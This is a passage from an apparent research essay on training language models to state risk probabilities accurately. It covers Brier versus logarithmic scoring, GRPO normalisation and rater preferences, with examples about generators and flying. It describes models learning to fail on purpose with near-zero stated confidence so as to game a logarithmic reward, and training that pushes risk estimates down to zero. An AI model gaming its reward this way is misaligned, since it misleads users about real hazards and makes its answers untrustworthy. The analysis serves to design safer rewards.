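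Replacing the Brier rule with the logarithmic rule in this reward can give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose its best answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the logarithmic penalty, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 50 percent earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero earns about 0. Under the Brier rule, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average, more than the deliberately wrong answer.

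*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models learn to fail selectively under badly designed rewards. It also identified which rewards prevent this, including a hybrid that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Under the hybrid, a model that said "no harm will follow" with complete confidence would receive an unlimited penalty if harm followed. The hybrid would penalize absolute reassurance as the logarithmic rule does, without giving the model a reason to make deliberate mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested it on reading and mathematics questions, not on hazards.

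A model's confidence in its answer is also different from the probability of harm. A model can be 99 percent sure that running a generator in a garage is dangerous without knowing whether it would kill 1 owner in 100 or 1 in 10. Calibrated disclosure requires estimating that probability, which is closer to forecasting. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability of real events, with the negative Brier score as its reward. *FutureWorld* uses the same reward, and its agents' forecasts improved over eight days of training.

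*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that, after enough such training, models' predictions may become too extreme, drifting towards 0 or 100 percent. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the training update may not preserve the incentives of a proper scoring rule.

The training method GRPO can remove the incentive to state a risk accurately. It has the model make several predictions for each question and, in its original form, divides the differences between their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose a harm has a 2 percent risk and the model's predictions are close to that. In the 98 of 100 cases without harm, the Brier rule pushes the prediction down slightly. In the 2 cases with harm, it pushes the prediction up 49 times as hard, so the pushes balance. Dividing by the spread makes every push equally strong, so the 98 pushes down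 outweigh the 2 pushes up, and the model learns to say that the risk is zero.

### Whether accurate figures help

Some travellers will read that flying is far safer and still be terrified. The experiment with electric shocks suggested that numbers may do little to reduce dread. But a frightened traveller who knows the figures can still make an informed choice. That choice depends on values that the figures don't measure, and exaggerating or hiding the risk would prevent the traveller from making it.

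Training could also remove accurate figures if raters like them less. Suppose raters chose between two versions of an answer only by how much they trusted the number, and their trust varied as in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. A version with a range would beat one without it about 46 percent of the time, and a version with a vague caveat would win about 35 percent of the time. If the base model included a range in half its answers, training at an optimisation strength of β = 5 would reduce that share to 30 percent. A vague caveat that also started in half the answers would fall to 4 percent. Raters who saw both versions side by side might react more strongly than the participants, who each saw only one. To avoid this effect, developers could score the figures with a rule and ask raters only about clarity and kindness.

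An accurate warning about generators is already frightening, though an exaggerated one might scare more owners into moving theirs. But exaggeration can also drive people towards another hazard, as it may have done after the pill warning. An owner too afraid to use a generator anywhere might burn charcoal indoors for warmth, which CPSC warns can also produce lethal carbon monoxide. Hnatov's records include deaths in which people used a generator and also used a cooking appliance for heat.

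Someone in distress may need help or sympathy before statistics. If a user writes that they have a headache and the generator is running in the garage, the answer should begin by telling them to get everyone outside and call for help. A nervous flyer may take in the figures better after a sympathetic sentence. But neither should replace the information. A 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. This may leave the people most likely to misjudge a risk without an accurate figure.

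There is little direct evidence that accurate figures change what people do. In the pill scare, a risk figure changed behaviour on a large scale, but the figure was misleading. The trust experiments did not measure behaviour. The dispute over asbestos in New York schools suggests that describing the alternative can matter as much as stating the size of the risk.

Researchers could test this safely on the flight question by giving some travellers a short accurate answer and others the same answer with figures, then asking how they travelled. With about 1,560 people per group, the study could detect a fall from 50 to 45 percent in the share who drove. Each person who took a single flight instead of driving would avoid about 7 micromorts.
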